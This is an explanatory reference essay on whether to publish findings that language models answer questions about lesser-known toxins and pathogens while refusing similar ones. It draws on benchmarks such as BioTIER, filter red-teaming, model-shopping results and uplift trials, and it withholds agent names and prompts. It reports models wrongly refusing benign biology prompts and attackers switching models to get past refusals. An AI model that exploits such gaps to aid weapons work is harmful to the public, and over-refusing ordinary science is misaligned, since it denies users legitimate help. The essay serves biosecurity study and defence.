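# Publishing findings about dangerous agents that language models fail to refuse

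## What a refusal gap is and why naming one can do harm

A refusal gap is a set of dangerous requests that a language model answers although it refuses comparable ones. The gaps considered here involve toxins and pathogens, together called agents. A chat model may refuse every question about producing a notorious poison but answer the same questions about a lesser-known agent, one that can cause serious harm but is seldom mentioned in public discussion of weapons. Whoever finds such a gap has to decide how much to publish, because the details that let a developer repair the gap could also help someone exploit it.

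In an invented example, a tester asks a model the same hundred dangerous questions about each of three agents. The model refuses 97 of them for agent A, 94 for agent B and 12 for agent C. If C is roughly as dangerous as A and B, the model has a refusal gap at C, but if C is harmless in practice, refusing only 12 questions may be appropriate. Calling the agents "comparable" therefore requires a judgement about how dangerous they are, which cannot be made by counting refusals.

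### How a model comes to decline a request

Developers first train a language model on a very large body of text, including much published biology and chemistry, and only afterwards train it to decline some requests. The simplest way to do this is to show the model harmful questions paired with refusals until it refuses similar questions. Newer models also learn by reinforcement, in which the developer rewards responses that meet a standard. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (OpenAI, 2026) describes models that learn in this way to reason at length before answering, which allows them to follow the company's written safety policies.

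Developers add further safeguards around the trained model. In its account of preparing Astra for release, OpenAI lists the layers it uses against cyber misuse: the model's own refusals, classifiers that guard the system as a whole, and offline detection of abuse. A classifier here is a separate program that can score the user's request, the model's answer, or both together as harmful or harmless.

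*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) explains how Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, builds such filters. An earlier version had one classifier for the request and another for the answer. Some answers look harmless without the question, so the newer version scores the answer in the context of the request as the answer is being written. Running this on every conversation takes a lot of computing, so the team put two classifiers in sequence. The first needs little computing and screens everything. In one version it passed about a tenth of the traffic to a more accurate classifier, which made the decision. The final system flagged 0.05% of real traffic in a trial, against 0.38% for its predecessor. Even that earlier rate, together with the computing required, had limited the predecessor's practical use. Developers therefore have good reason to define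 narrowly what they block, but any narrow definition may miss some dangerous requests.

In the same work, human testers spent more than 1,700 hours trying to break the filters, and none found a single method that drew fully detailed answers to all eight target questions from the final system. This is good evidence that the filters resist trickery, but much weaker evidence that they cover the range of agents someone might ask about, since eight questions cannot span that range.

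A trained refusal and a filter's block can look much alike to the user. *BioSecBench-Refusal* (Wintermute, Bhasin and colleagues, 2026) separated them by the traces that each provider's filter leaves in the session record. It tested 16 combinations of a model and the software that lets it work as an agent, and in most of them the provider's filter caused more refusals than the model did. A request must pass both layers to get an answer, so a refusal gap in a filtered model means that both the training and the filter failed.

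### Why refusals can follow familiar names

If most of the examples used in safety training mention the same few famous agents, a model may learn to associate refusal with those names more than with the danger the agents pose. Several experiments offer evidence on whether this happens, but none tested lesser-known agents directly.

*Refuse without Refusal* (2026) gives the clearest example of a model learning to associate refusal with a particular word. The researchers made five training sets from the same 256 harmful questions, one for each of five keywords. In each set, the roughly 51 responses to questions containing the chosen keyword opened with an explicit statement of refusal, while the others only gave reasons. They then tested the resulting models on 250 harmless questions that sounded harmful, 50 for each keyword. Each model became less willing to answer the harmless questions that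 contained its own keyword, and its behaviour on the rest hardly changed.

*Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (2026) reports a related effect in versions of Llama 2 and Llama 3, two older Meta models. The researchers removed the harmful content from training questions and kept the innocent phrasing. The models often refused even this phrasing, but they refused it less as the researchers reworded it further from the original.

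Both experiments measured excessive refusal of harmless questions. A refusal gap is the reverse error. If wording triggers refusals, a dangerous question in unfamiliar wording may not trigger one, but this is an inference. Wintermute and colleagues come closer to testing it. They wrote 61 routine tasks drawn from published biology, many full of alarming vocabulary, and 46 fictional tasks whose hazard was hidden in an attached file, such as a protein sequence. Refusal rates ran from 7% to 74% on the routine tasks and from 1% to 62% on the hazardous ones, and nearly every configuration refused the routine tasks more often. Configurations that refused more of one kind also refused more of the other (a correlation of 0.91). Wintermute and colleagues conclude that surface text drives both.

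That conclusion is plausible, but the correlation alone does not establish it, because a provider that is stricter about all biology would produce the same pattern. The hazards were also deliberately hard to find. And the results go out of date quickly. LatchBio, whose staff helped write the benchmark, later reported that Grok 4.6, a newer model from xAI, did better on it than any model the company had tested before.

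Filters can have the same weakness because of how they define harmful content. For one experiment in *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), Anthropic's researchers wrote a description of harmful content and used it to generate training examples for a filter. The description covers conversations about acquiring, producing or weaponising any "Schedule-1 chemical", a reference to the official list attached to the Chemical Weapons Convention. This definition is clear and easy to check, but it covers only chemicals on that list. Only testing can show how far the trained filter generalises beyond the list, and a filter in commercial use may have a much broader definition.

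### BioTIER and the theme without a name

The running example in the rest of this reference is a benchmark from SecureBio, a biosecurity research organisation in Cambridge, Massachusetts. *BioTIER* (Marshall, Medeiros and colleagues, 2026) aims to measure whether models refuse dangerous questions about biology without also refusing harmless ones. Fifteen specialists with doctorates wrote 542 prompts by hand, and a prompt entered the set only after three rounds of review and a consensus to include it.

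The prompts fall into three sets. The first has 249 prompts on the narrow band of knowledge that could contribute to a catastrophe, and SecureBio holds that models should refuse to answer these for general users. The second has 149 prompts on dual-use research, which is useful in medicine but could also help an attacker. SecureBio recommends that models refuse to answer these for the general public but answer them for verified scientists. An ordinary user should therefore be refused on all 398 prompts in these two sets. The third set has 144 benign prompts, some deliberately close to the boundary, and a model should answer them all. The prompts vary in agent, tone and phrasing so that a model cannot score well by recognising a few pathogens or alarming words.

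The team then put every prompt ten times to each of 52 models from ten developers. Each prompt was sent on its own, with no follow-up questions and no attempt to trick the model. A block reported by the provider's system counted as a refusal. Otherwise, three smaller language models judged by majority vote whether the response contained the specific substance that the prompt asked for. A substantive answer counted as an answer even if it came with warnings, and a vague or evasive one counted as a refusal. The three judges agreed in about 96% of cases.

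Refusal rates on the 398 prompts ranged from 5.6%, for an open-weight model, to 96.4%, for Claude Sonnet 4.6. (Anyone can download an open-weight model's parameters, so its developer cannot recall or repair released copies.) The best open-weight model refused 47.1%. Only 10 of the 398 prompts were refused by every model in at least seven of ten runs. Claude Sonnet 4.6, the strictest model, also answered only 76.3% of the benign prompts, while most models answered more than 98%. The wrongly refused prompts clustered near the boundary of danger, which suggests misjudgement of borderline cases more than a general aversion to biology. These figures come from particular weeks in 2026, and when four models were retested in July, the results for three of them changed by 12 to 28 percentage points.

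SecureBio sorted its prompts into themes, each a distinct area of biological risk. One theme made up 42–45% of all the prompts that the four best models wrongly answered, partly because those models got little else wrong. They answered up to 83% of the prompts in that theme, and most of the 52 models answered all of them. Marshall and colleagues call the theme a blind spot and, for safety, print only a code in place of its name.

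The study does not establish why models fail to refuse questions on this theme. Possible causes include unfamiliar vocabulary, developers leaving the topic out of their policies, and developers disagreeing with SecureBio about its danger. The team also did not score the answers for accuracy or usefulness. Wrong or useless instructions would count as answers, so the rates set an upper limit on the information available and do not measure how much it would help anyone do harm.

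A theme covers an area of knowledge, so someone who learned its name would still have to work out which questions within it were worth asking. The name of a single toxin or pathogen leaves far less to work out, since anyone can type it into a search engine or chat window. SecureBio's reason for hiding a theme therefore applies more strongly to a refusal gap for a single agent.

BioTIER's records do note the agent that a prompt mentions, and a separate tag marks prompts about agents on the Select Agent list, the US government's public list of regulated pathogens and toxins, maintained by the Department of Health and Human Services and the Department of Agriculture. The tag lets a developer keep restrictions on listed agents even for verified researchers. The list is a useful minimum, but it would be misleading to treat it as the limit of what is hazardous. Lewis, Millett and colleagues (2018)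 point out in *Information Hazards in Biotechnology* that American policy on dual-use research at the time covered seven kinds of experiment on a subset of the listed organisms, and that work outside those limits could easily produce hazardous information. A lesser-known agent may be on the list or off it, because an agent can be publicly listed for years without coming up in any public discussion of weapons.

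### Information hazards and attention hazards

Naming an agent could do harm even when its toxicity is already in the scientific literature. The usual term for this kind of risk, "information hazard", comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom. *Information Hazards* (Bostrom, 2011) defines it as a risk that comes from spreading true information, or from the chance of its spreading, where the information could cause harm or help someone to cause it. Bostrom sets aside falsehoods, though they can also do damage. Lewis and colleagues adopt Bostrom's definition for biology.

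Bostrom then distinguishes hazards by what one person passes to another. Specific data, such as the genetic sequence of a lethal pathogen, create a data hazard. A general idea can create an idea hazard without any detail, if a capable reader can fill in the rest. Drawing attention to a potent idea or fact creates an attention hazard if it increases the risk, even when the idea or fact is already public. Bostrom reasons that there are countless ways of doing harm, and an adversary has to search through many poor ones to find one that is effective. A publication that points to a few promising candidates shortens that search. It follows, as Bostrom notes, that the better defenders concentrate on their worst weaknesses, the more useful their conclusions are to an attacker.

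Under this distinction, the finding about agent C has two parts. The first is that C is dangerous, which is already known, so repeating it creates at most an attention hazard. The second is that a certain model answers questions about C, which is new information that perhaps nobody had before the test. Defending publication on the ground that "the toxin is in every textbook" addresses only the first part.

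The history of biological weapons offers some support for the idea that attention alone can move an adversary. Lewis and colleagues mention that the public renunciation of biological weapons in the Geneva protocols led Japan to think Western powers found such weapons useful, and that American worry about bioterrorism prompted al-Qaeda to start its own programme. They give each episode part of a sentence and cite one secondary source for it. Both episodes concern biological weapons as a class, so they show that public alarm can lead an adversary to pursue such weapons, but not how much naming a single agent would help an adversary who had already decided to pursue them.

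Withholding a finding can also be risky. Bostrom warns that clumsy suppression often backfires, because an adversary who notices it may infer that the hidden information is valuable. An obvious omission in a paper could have this effect, though the adversary would still have to work out which agent was left out.

### What a report can reveal

A report on a refusal gap can reveal the agent, the model that answers questions about it, and the wording that gets the answer. It can reveal any of these without the others, and each disclosure does a different kind of harm.

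The agent's name creates the attention hazard, and it stays useful to an attacker even after a developer teaches the model to refuse questions about C, because C is still as toxic and the literature on it is still available. An attacker can use the model's name to find a source of help. That information stops being useful if the developer hosts the model and closes the gap, but it stays useful indefinitely for copies of an open-weight model. BioTIER shows that a paper can publish one without the other, since it names all 52 models with their overall scores but withholds the theme.

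A prompt's wording matters most when the answer depends on a trick, because the trick may work for many other subjects. A plain refusal gap may involve no trick. BioTIER's prompts were direct single questions, and anyone who knows the agent and the model in such a case could write a similar question. An author who removes the prompts but keeps the sentence "model M answers questions about agent C" has withheld very little.

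Developers need these same details to fix the gap. SecureBio's *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER* describes using topical gaps to build more detailed tests and to inform developers so they can patch the weakness. A developer told only that its model is weak on "some lesser-known agents" has to repeat the search. Given only the name of C, it might train the model to refuse at that word. The keyword experiment suggests that the model could then refuse harmless questions about C, while its responses about an equally dangerous agent D would not change.

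Readers also have a legitimate interest in the details, because a finding that nobody can examine may be wrong. Lewis and colleagues describe a case from microbiology. In 2013 researchers announced a new type of botulinum toxin that existing antitoxins did not neutralise. With the journal's agreement, they withheld its genetic sequence to avoid helping anyone produce it. This limited the number of groups that could work on a countermeasure and delayed the correction of a claim that was partly mistaken. When other laboratories eventually received strains of the organism, their results contradicted the earlier findings on both the sequence and the antitoxins.

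A tester who reports a refusal gap can make similar errors. They may have overrated the danger of C, mistaken vague answers for useful ones, or tested the model in a week when it behaved unusually. Outsiders could detect the first error only if they knew what C was, and the second only if they saw the answers. The tester can give a developer this information privately, but publishing it for sceptical scientists would also give it to attackers.

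## Estimating how much harm a published name would add

A published name does harm only through a chain of events. Someone who wants to cause harm, and has the means to try, must read it. That person must be someone who would otherwise have missed the gap. The name must then change what they attempt, and the change must make them more likely to succeed. Multiplying an estimate for each step gives the expected harm that publication adds:

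*added harm = capable, ill-intentioned readers × chance that they would otherwise have missed the gap × chance that the name changes their choice × increase in their chance of success × loss from a successful attack*

The benefit of publishing is that the developer may fix the gap sooner. Until it is fixed, attackers may find and use it on their own, so every month carries some risk. The size of the benefit is that monthly risk multiplied by the number of months saved.

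In an invented example, five capable and ill-intentioned people read a paper that names agent C. Each would otherwise have had a 0.2 chance of missing the gap. The name has a 0.1 chance of changing what each of them attempts, and the change adds 0.01 to the chance of success. The expected added harm is 5 × 0.2 × 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.001 of the damage that a successful attack would do. Suppose also that the open gap carries a background risk of 0.0005 of that damage each month, and that public naming gets it repaired three months sooner. The expected benefit is then 0.0015 of that damage, which is greater than the added harm, so naming is the better choice in this example.

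Now suppose that a private report would bring the repair just as quickly. Publication saves no time, so its benefit is zero while its cost is still 0.001, and naming loses. It also loses if the model is open-weight, since no repair can reach released copies. An author should therefore compare publication with the best private alternative, since a comparison with silence credits publication with a repair that a private message might have achieved. (The nearest evidence on whether publicity speeds up repairs comes from software flaws.)

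The loss appears on both sides of the comparison, so an author can make it without estimating how many people an attack would kill. The other inputs are harder to avoid. If each of the four numbers used to calculate the expected harm could be three times too high or too low, the result could be anywhere from about 0.00001 to 0.08 of the loss. That range is too wide to justify a decision. The model is more useful for finding which guess the decision depends on and checking whether there is any evidence about it.

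There is little evidence on the number of readers. *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (Peppin, Reuel and colleagues, 2025) cites estimates that only about 30,000 people worldwide have the specialist skills and access to materials that a biological attack would require. If one in 6,000 of them were an ill-intentioned reader of the paper, there would be five such readers. Nobody knows the real share, and the number of capable people must vary by agent. The count should also cover the whole life of the publication, because new readers can come across the name for years, while the benefit of a faster repair ends when the developer would have closed the gap anyway.

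### The chance of finding the gap anyway

Publishing a gap does less harm and more good when attackers can easily find it without the publication, which is called independent discovery. They learn little from the paper, and the open gap is dangerous, so a faster repair is worth a lot. If attackers would seldom find the gap themselves, they learn much more from the paper, and leaving the gap open is less of a threat.

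If the chance that an attacker would otherwise miss the gap is 0.8 in the example instead of 0.2, the harm added by naming rises from 0.001 to 0.004. The background risk also falls, because only a fifth of attackers would find the gap unaided, down from four fifths. If it falls in proportion, three months of background risk come to about 0.0004, and naming adds roughly ten times as much harm as it prevents. An author who argues that naming adds little harm because attackers would surely find the gap anyway cannot consistently argue that the gap is safe to leave open for a while.

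Anyone with an account can look for gaps in a model's refusals, and other research teams may already have the same result. Marshall and colleagues measured how many more answers an attacker could get by switching between models, which they call "model shopping". The least cautious of the 52 models answered 379 of BioTIER's 398 dangerous prompts. Adding a second model raised the total to 384, and six models together reached 388, the maximum possible because every model refused the other ten.

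Someone who already has agent C in mind, then, will rarely have trouble finding a model that will discuss it. Publishing the name of one such model adds little to what that person could learn in a few minutes of trying. Fixing one model also helps less, because an attacker it refuses can usually use another.

Both conclusions are weaker for the most capable models. Marshall and colleagues note that open-weight models, which are over-represented among the permissive ones, are still less capable than the best closed models, whose developers keep the parameters private. The four leading closed models that the team retested in July 2026 together answered about 60% of the prompts, and one of the four added nothing to that total. Gaps are less common in models of this class, so an attacker learns more from the name of a model that has one. Fixing the gap also removes help that a weaker model may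 not be able to provide.

The agent's name is different, because the specialists who wrote BioTIER's prompts already knew what to ask and an attacker might not. The figure of 379 out of 398 measures how often a model answers once someone has asked, not how often an attacker would think to ask. A model that answers almost every question also doesn't single out agent C by answering questions about it.

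An author should therefore estimate the chance of independent discovery separately for the model and for the agent. As an invented example, suppose the chance of otherwise missing the model is 0.05, the chance of otherwise missing the agent is 0.7, and the other inputs are as before. Naming the model then adds an expected harm of 0.00025 of the loss, and naming the agent adds 0.0035. The real values are unknown, but BioTIER supports a low value only for the model.

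### Whether a name changes what an attacker attempts

The evidence for this input is historical, because no one can run an experiment on whether terrorists respond to publications. The most directly relevant document is a memorandum of 15 April 1999 by Ayman al-Zawahiri, then the deputy leader of al-Qaeda. Lewis and colleagues claim in passing that American worry about bioterrorism prompted the group to start its own programme, and they are probably relying on this memorandum.

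René Pita and Rohan Gunaratna quote the memorandum at length in the Combating Terrorism Center's *Revisiting al-Qa`ida's Anthrax Program*. The text came from one of two computers that Alan Cullison, a *Wall Street Journal* reporter, bought in Kabul after the American-led invasion. In it, al-Zawahiri told Muhammad Atef, the head of al-Qaeda's military committee, about a book he had been reading. He wrote that the group had overlooked these weapons, for all their danger, until "the enemy drew our attention to them" with frequent warnings about how easily someone could make them from common materials. He recommended finding a specialist and attached a list of further reading from the book, including articles in well-known scientific journals. The programme began the following month.

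This is unusually good evidence that public warnings can create an attention hazard. A man with the power to start a weapons programme wrote privately to a colleague that Western officials' warnings had drawn his group's attention to the subject, and he had no obvious reason to flatter those officials. The information he went on to collect was already in print, but by his account the group had not been looking at it.

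However, the memorandum supports less than people sometimes draw from it. George Tenet, who directed the CIA at the time, said instead that al-Qaeda's interest followed the 1995 nerve gas attack on the Tokyo subway by the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo. Both accounts could be partly true. Osama bin Laden had also declared in 1998 that acquiring weapons of mass destruction was a religious duty, so the group wanted such weapons before al-Zawahiri wrote. Harvard's Belfer Center judges that the anthrax project was probably a second way to achieve the effect of a nuclear bomb, in case the group failed to get one. On this reading, the warnings affected the group's choice of weapon but not its intention. The third input in the model measures such changes in the choice of weapon.

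It is also unclear how specific the warnings were. In the surviving passage al-Zawahiri wrote only of "these weapons", which the journalist Peter Bergen, in an extract from his book posted by 911plus, takes to mean both chemical and biological weapons. Pita and Gunaratna suggest that al-Zawahiri may have been thinking of a television appearance in November 1997, when William Cohen, the American defence secretary, held up a five-pound bag of sugar and said that the same amount of anthrax, spread over Washington, would kill half the population. A photograph of Cohen with the bag was allegedly found in Afghanistan. If the suggestion is right, the warning named the agent that al-Qaeda then pursued. But anthrax was already the best-known biological weapon, and anyone reading the literature would soon have come across it. We can therefore learn little from the case about what happens when someone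 names an agent that readers would not otherwise have found.

Al-Zawahiri recalled the claim that the weapons were easy to make. A report of a refusal gap can carry a similar message, because readers learn from it that an agent is dangerous and that a patient, well-read assistant will answer questions about it. An author who withholds C's name but stresses how freely the models answered still encourages readers to pursue such an agent, even though they don't learn which one.

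The programme's later history bears on the next input, success. The programme began with a budget of $2,000 to $4,000. The microbiologist al-Qaeda recruited could not obtain a strain that causes disease, and al-Zawahiri dismissed him in 2000. A successor worked in a laboratory in Kandahar until the invasion of 2001 forced the group to abandon it. In the model's terms, the warnings may have had a large effect on choice and almost none on success, so the product of the two would be small.

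The case also can't be used to estimate a frequency. The memorandum survived because a journalist happened to buy the computer that held it, and groups that heard the same warnings and ignored them had no reason to write anything down. The memorandum shows that a warning can change a group's choice, but not whether the chance of that is 0.01 or 0.5.

### How much unrefused answers raise the chance of success

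*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial that bears on this input. The 153 participants, mostly undergraduates, had little or no laboratory experience. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, they came to a laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts, for 39 sessions of four hours each. The trial randomly assigned 76 of them to use the internet alone and 77 to use the internet together with the leading language models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. The providers' safety classifiers were off, so the trial comes close to measuring what a model's answers add to the internet when no filter blocks them.

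The participants worked on five tasks that together imitate the production of a virus from its genetic sequence: handling small volumes of liquid accurately, keeping human cells alive, assembling pieces of DNA, producing a harmless laboratory virus and measuring RNA. The researchers gave them goals but no instructions, and they had to choose the right materials from an inventory that also listed irrelevant ones. The staff who assessed the results did not know which group a sample came from. Before the trial began, the team registered completion of the three central tasks (cell culture, DNA assembly and virus production) as its main measure.

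Four of the 77 people with language models completed all three tasks (5.2%), compared with 5 of the 76 with the internet alone (6.6%). A difference that small could easily arise by chance. No single task showed a statistically significant difference in the full group either, though cell culture came close, with success rates of 68.8% with language models and 55.3% without. Among the 128 people who attended at least 35 sessions, the difference in cell culture was significant (79.7% against 62.5%). People with language models also succeeded at that task about six days earlier.

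So few people finished that Hong and colleagues pooled the results of all five tasks in a statistical model, which they had not planned in advance. They estimated that access to language models multiplies the chance of success on a typical task of this kind by 1.42, with a 95% range from 0.74 to 2.62. That range includes a somewhat lower chance of success, no effect and a much higher chance. In a separate analysis, they divided four of the tasks into smaller steps, and the group with language models was ahead at 21 of the 22. The models seem to have helped people start and get further, even when they did not finish.

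The models often proposed wrong DNA sequences and wrong materials, and novices could not always tell. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single language model, which is plausible for work that people learn by watching someone do it. People who used the models more did no better at cell culture than those who used them less.

To apply these results to the harm model, suppose an attacker's chance of success without help is 0.02, an invented figure. Multiplying it by 1.42 adds 0.0084, which is close to the 0.01 in the example. The upper end of the range, 2.62, adds about 0.032. That raises the expected harm from naming to about 0.0032 and makes naming the worse choice even when it speeds the repair by three months. At the lower end, the attacker becomes less likely to succeed. The best available trial therefore doesn't settle whether this input is positive or negative, and its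 size could vary several-fold.

The trial was too small for the success rates that occurred. The team had planned for 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the other group to complete the central tasks. At the rates they saw, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. The result is therefore weak evidence that the models give no help, and somewhat better evidence that they did not make novices several times more likely to succeed. The participants also did not have to acquire materials or set up a laboratory, and they did the tasks separately instead of carrying one project through. Hong and colleagues warn against treating the result as an estimate of the worst case, because models and users will improve.

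The trial's use of novices is a more serious limit for the question of naming. *LLMs didn't help novices build viruses*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, calls the trial important but argues that help for novices is probably the wrong thing to measure when the concern is the most extreme outcomes. The harm model also suggests this, because its first input is the number of capable readers. Someone with laboratory training can spot a wrong sequence and ask a better question next time. The trial can't show whether that person would gain more than a novice from the same answers, or less because they already know most of what the model could tell them.

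The study also had every participant work towards the same virus, and varied only the help available. A published name has its effect earlier, by changing which agent an attacker tries to produce. Switching to C raises the chance of success if C is easier to produce than the agent the attacker would otherwise have chosen, even if the model's answers are useless, and lowers it if C is harder, as al-Qaeda's interest in anthrax may have done. An author can roughly estimate this effect by asking a specialist how C compares with the better-known alternatives, which studies of language models can't show.

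### Whether the information is already public

A developer told about a refusal gap may answer that the model only repeated what anyone can find in a library. Peppin and colleagues, who include staff of the model developers Cohere and Mistral, make this argument more generally. They reviewed the available research on whether language models help people plan biological attacks, and concluded that the models of the time did not meaningfully increase the risk compared with access to the internet. They also quote an American government commission, which found in January 2024 that language models provided no information that wasn't already online.

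The review rests on a handful of early studies. In one, researchers at RAND, a policy research organisation, asked 45 people to plan an attack, some with the internet alone and some with a language model as well. The plans made with a model did not score significantly higher. OpenAI ran a similar study with 100 people and also found no significant difference. Peppin and colleagues add that gathering information is only an early stage of an attack, which also takes materials, equipment and practical skill. Hong and colleagues' laboratory results are consistent with that.

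Later evidence weakens the first part of the argument. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), novices worked on written biology problems, spending up to 13 hours on the longest. Those with language models were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet (95% range 2.63 to 6.87). On three of the four tests for which the researchers had scores from experts using only the internet, the novices with models outscored the experts. Much of the information the control group needed was presumably online, so information can be public and still be out of practical reach for someone who cannot find it, recognise it or put it together. These were computer-based tasks, though, and the laboratory trial suggests that much of the advantage disappears in hands-on laboratory work.

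A more basic problem is that these studies all gave participants a question and compared ways of answering it, whereas an attention hazard concerns which question a person asks in the first place. Even if a model and a textbook gave identical answers about agent C, a reader who had never heard of C would not look it up in either. Al-Zawahiri's reading list also consisted entirely of material already in print.

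The developer's argument also weakens the case for publishing C's name, which its supporters may not intend. If the model's answers add nothing to public sources, the open gap carries almost no background risk, and the developer has a fair reason not to hurry the repair. But quick repair is the main benefit that could justify publishing the name, and it would now achieve little. Naming the model would do hardly any harm either, but the harm from naming the agent would remain because it never depended on the quality of the model's answers.

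### The case for naming, and the reply

The calculation so far has counted only one benefit of publishing the name, a faster repair by one developer, but other people could use the name too. DNA synthesis companies screen orders for dangerous sequences, and they could check whether their screening covers C. Hospitals and poison centres could learn to recognise its effects and see whether they have a treatment. Other developers could test their own models, and BioTIER's unnamed theme suggests that they would need to, since most of the models shared that weakness. If the team had told only one developer, the weakness would have remained in nearly all the other models.

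A warning that doesn't name the agent gives these people almost nothing to act on. A hospital cannot prepare for "a lesser-known toxin", and a busy safety team is likely to put such a message aside. Publishing only a vague warning may therefore cause some of the harm, by telling attackers that there is something to look for, while providing little of the benefit.

Publishing the name can reduce expected harm even when no one can repair the model, because hospitals and screeners can use it to prepare. In the invented example, the background risk of 0.0005 a month comes to 0.006 of the loss over a year. If preparation reduced the damage from such attacks by a quarter, it would prevent 0.0015 of the loss a year, which is more than the 0.001 that publishing the name adds. This is true for an open-weight model too. The earlier conclusion that publishing the name does more harm than good when no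 one can repair the model holds only if the name is useful solely for repair.

But most of these defenders can receive the name privately. There are few developers of leading models and few large DNA-synthesis companies, and national health agencies have channels for confidential warnings. SecureBio offers BioTIER to developers for testing models before release, so each can look for its own weak themes without a public announcement. If the people who can act on the name already have it, publication mainly adds readers whom nobody has checked, and the benefit falls back towards zero while the risk remains.

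Health services and DNA screeners need to know that C is dangerous, what it does, and how to detect or treat it. A specialist can tell them this without mentioning any language model, often by pointing to existing literature. Only developers need to know that a model answers questions about C. Sending the two messages separately informs each group without publicizing which agent the model will discuss.

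This reply is persuasive where the recipients are known and willing to act. It is weaker for small developers, companies that build products on open-weight models, and hospitals in countries whose agencies would never be on a researcher's contact list. Private warnings are also easier to ignore, because nobody outside can see that the recipient did nothing. An author who wants to justify public naming should be able to say which defenders a private message would miss or fail to persuade, and what those defenders would do with the name. If the author's only reason is that the public deserves to know, that reason has no weight in the model, and the author would have to defend it as a principle worth some added risk.

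## Designing the test so that it produces less dangerous knowledge

A tester can prevent some of this harm before asking a model anything, because a study that never links an agent to a result has no dangerous name to publish or leak. However, most precautions also limit what the study can show.

### Choosing the agents

The most cautious choice is to take agents only from public regulatory lists. Governments have already judged these agents dangerous and published their names, so using them in a test adds no new claim about danger. For BioTIER's tag, Marshall and colleagues used the American list and that of the Australia Group, a set of countries that coordinate their export controls.

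A test limited to agents on an official list can find real gaps, because some listed agents are little known. It cannot show how models respond to questions about unlisted agents, where protection may be weakest. If a developer used an official list to define its filter, as Anthropic's researchers did for one experimental filter, a test limited to the same list would measure the filter where it works best.

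To test agents beyond those already listed, someone has to search the literature for ones that are dangerous and seldom discussed. The resulting shortlist is an attention hazard even if every model refuses every question, because it draws attention to those agents. It also depends on the tester's judgement of danger, which may be wrong. Starting with listed agents is therefore sensible, and a tester should go beyond them only when a developer or health agency is ready to receive and use the shortlist.

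If a tester chooses agents from a public list, readers can use the same list to work out which ones models refuse less often. Suppose a tester asks about 40 listed agents and reports, without naming any, that models refused 95% of questions about the ten most famous and 60% about the ten with the fewest press mentions. (These numbers are invented.) A reader can identify the second ten by counting press mentions. A sample of unlisted agents would be much harder to reconstruct.

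A tester who only wants to know whether models refuse according to a substance's notoriety can avoid dangerous agents. For *BioRefusalAudit*, a preprint from a weekend hackathon, DeLeeuw (2026) asked several small open-weight models about illegal drugs that the preprint classes as biologically non-toxic. Google's Gemma 2 refused between a quarter and a half of the questions about producing one of these drugs, but none of the questions that came close to hazardous biology. A small Llama model did the reverse. The evidence is weak because each figure for the drugs rests on three or four questions. The design needs no list of dangerous agents, but it also doesn't identify any particular gap for a developer to repair.

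### Choosing what to ask

Some of BioTIER's prompts name no agent and either ask about methods that apply to many agents or deliberately obscure the type of agent. A tester who uses only such prompts cannot produce a table of refusals by agent. The tester can also check whether a model notices danger without a familiar word as a cue. But the tester would miss a model's failure to refuse questions about one particular agent, because finding that gap requires asking comparable questions about several agents by name.

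Making the questions vague can also change the result. DeLeeuw's first prompts only described categories of request. Gemma 2 hedged on all 22 that came near hazardous biology, neither refusing nor properly answering. On 100 explicit prompts at the same level, it refused 67 and answered 33. Another model had written the explicit prompts, so the two sets may have differed in content as well as wording. But a team that used only the vague prompts would have missed both the refusals and the answers. The explicit set gives a more realistic picture but is more dangerous to keep.

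Another way to avoid dangerous answers is to ask the model to judge a request without carrying it out. Wintermute and colleagues ran their tasks both ways. In the judging version, they told the model that a task might or might not raise a biosecurity concern and had it reply "accept" or "refuse" and choose a reason from a fixed list. A program could then score the reply, and nobody had to read or store a dangerous answer.

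The drawback of asking a model only to judge a task is that its judgement may differ from what it does when a user asks for the task directly. GPT-5.5 itself declined about 4% of the routine biology tasks when asked to do them, but 20% in one configuration when asked only to judge them. Its provider's filter blocked about 40% either way. On the tasks with a hidden hazard, GPT-5.5 and Grok refused 14.5–19.6% when judging and 13% when asked to do the work. Wintermute and colleagues call these estimates preliminary, because the filters left few cases for the models to decide. Mentioning biosecurity may also make a model more careful, in which case a test that asks only for judgements will miss some refusal gaps.

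### Deciding how much to score

If testers record only whether the model answered, as SecureBio did for BioTIER, nobody has to work out whether the instructions are correct. But the result cannot show that an answer would help someone do harm. Peppin and colleagues argue that a claim about added biological risk requires both a sound account of how the harm would come about and a robust test of that account. A refusal rate measures only whether the model answers, which is one early step in that account.

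Scoring the quality of a model's answers also produces dangerous knowledge. To grade dangerous instructions, a specialist needs a marking scheme that lists what correct instructions contain. The scheme may be more dangerous than anything the model wrote, because the model makes mistakes that the scheme is meant to catch. The specialist's written corrections would pose the same hazard.

A small sample reduces this problem. In this reference's opening invented example, the model answered 88 of 100 questions about agent C. A specialist could read 20 of those answers and mark each one "useful" or "not useful", without comments. If 15 were useful, the true share of useful answers would probably lie between 53% and 89%. A developer could conclude from this that the gap matters, but not whether the answers about C are better than those about another agent.

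Even a yes-or-no score depends on how the tester counts evasive answers. Gemma 2's hedging on the vague prompts would score as perfect protection if counted as refusal, and as no protection if counted as an answer. Adding a third category for hedging avoids this problem without revealing anything more about the agents.

### Storing the answers and the table

BioTIER's design, with ten runs of 398 dangerous prompts on each of 52 models, generates about 207,000 responses, including refusals. Anyone who obtained these responses would have the most willing models' answers in one place and could compare them.

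Deleting the model's responses as soon as they are scored is safest, but then nobody can rescore them to correct a mistake. In DeLeeuw's study, a software fault wrongly labelled 29 of 75 responses as refusals, and DeLeeuw corrected the labels by rescoring the stored responses. A tester who had deleted the responses would have to query the model again, and a hosted model's behaviour might have changed by then. The tester would also have no evidence to show a developer who disputed the finding.

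Researchers who keep a model's answers have to guard them for as long as they keep them. *Will releasing the weights of future large language models grant widespread access* (2023) reports on a hackathon that explored whether such models could help people obtain pandemic agents. The researchers left the detailed chat logs out of the paper and offered to consider requests for more of them case by case. This kept the evidence available, but someone had to secure the logs and judge each request for as long as the offer stood.

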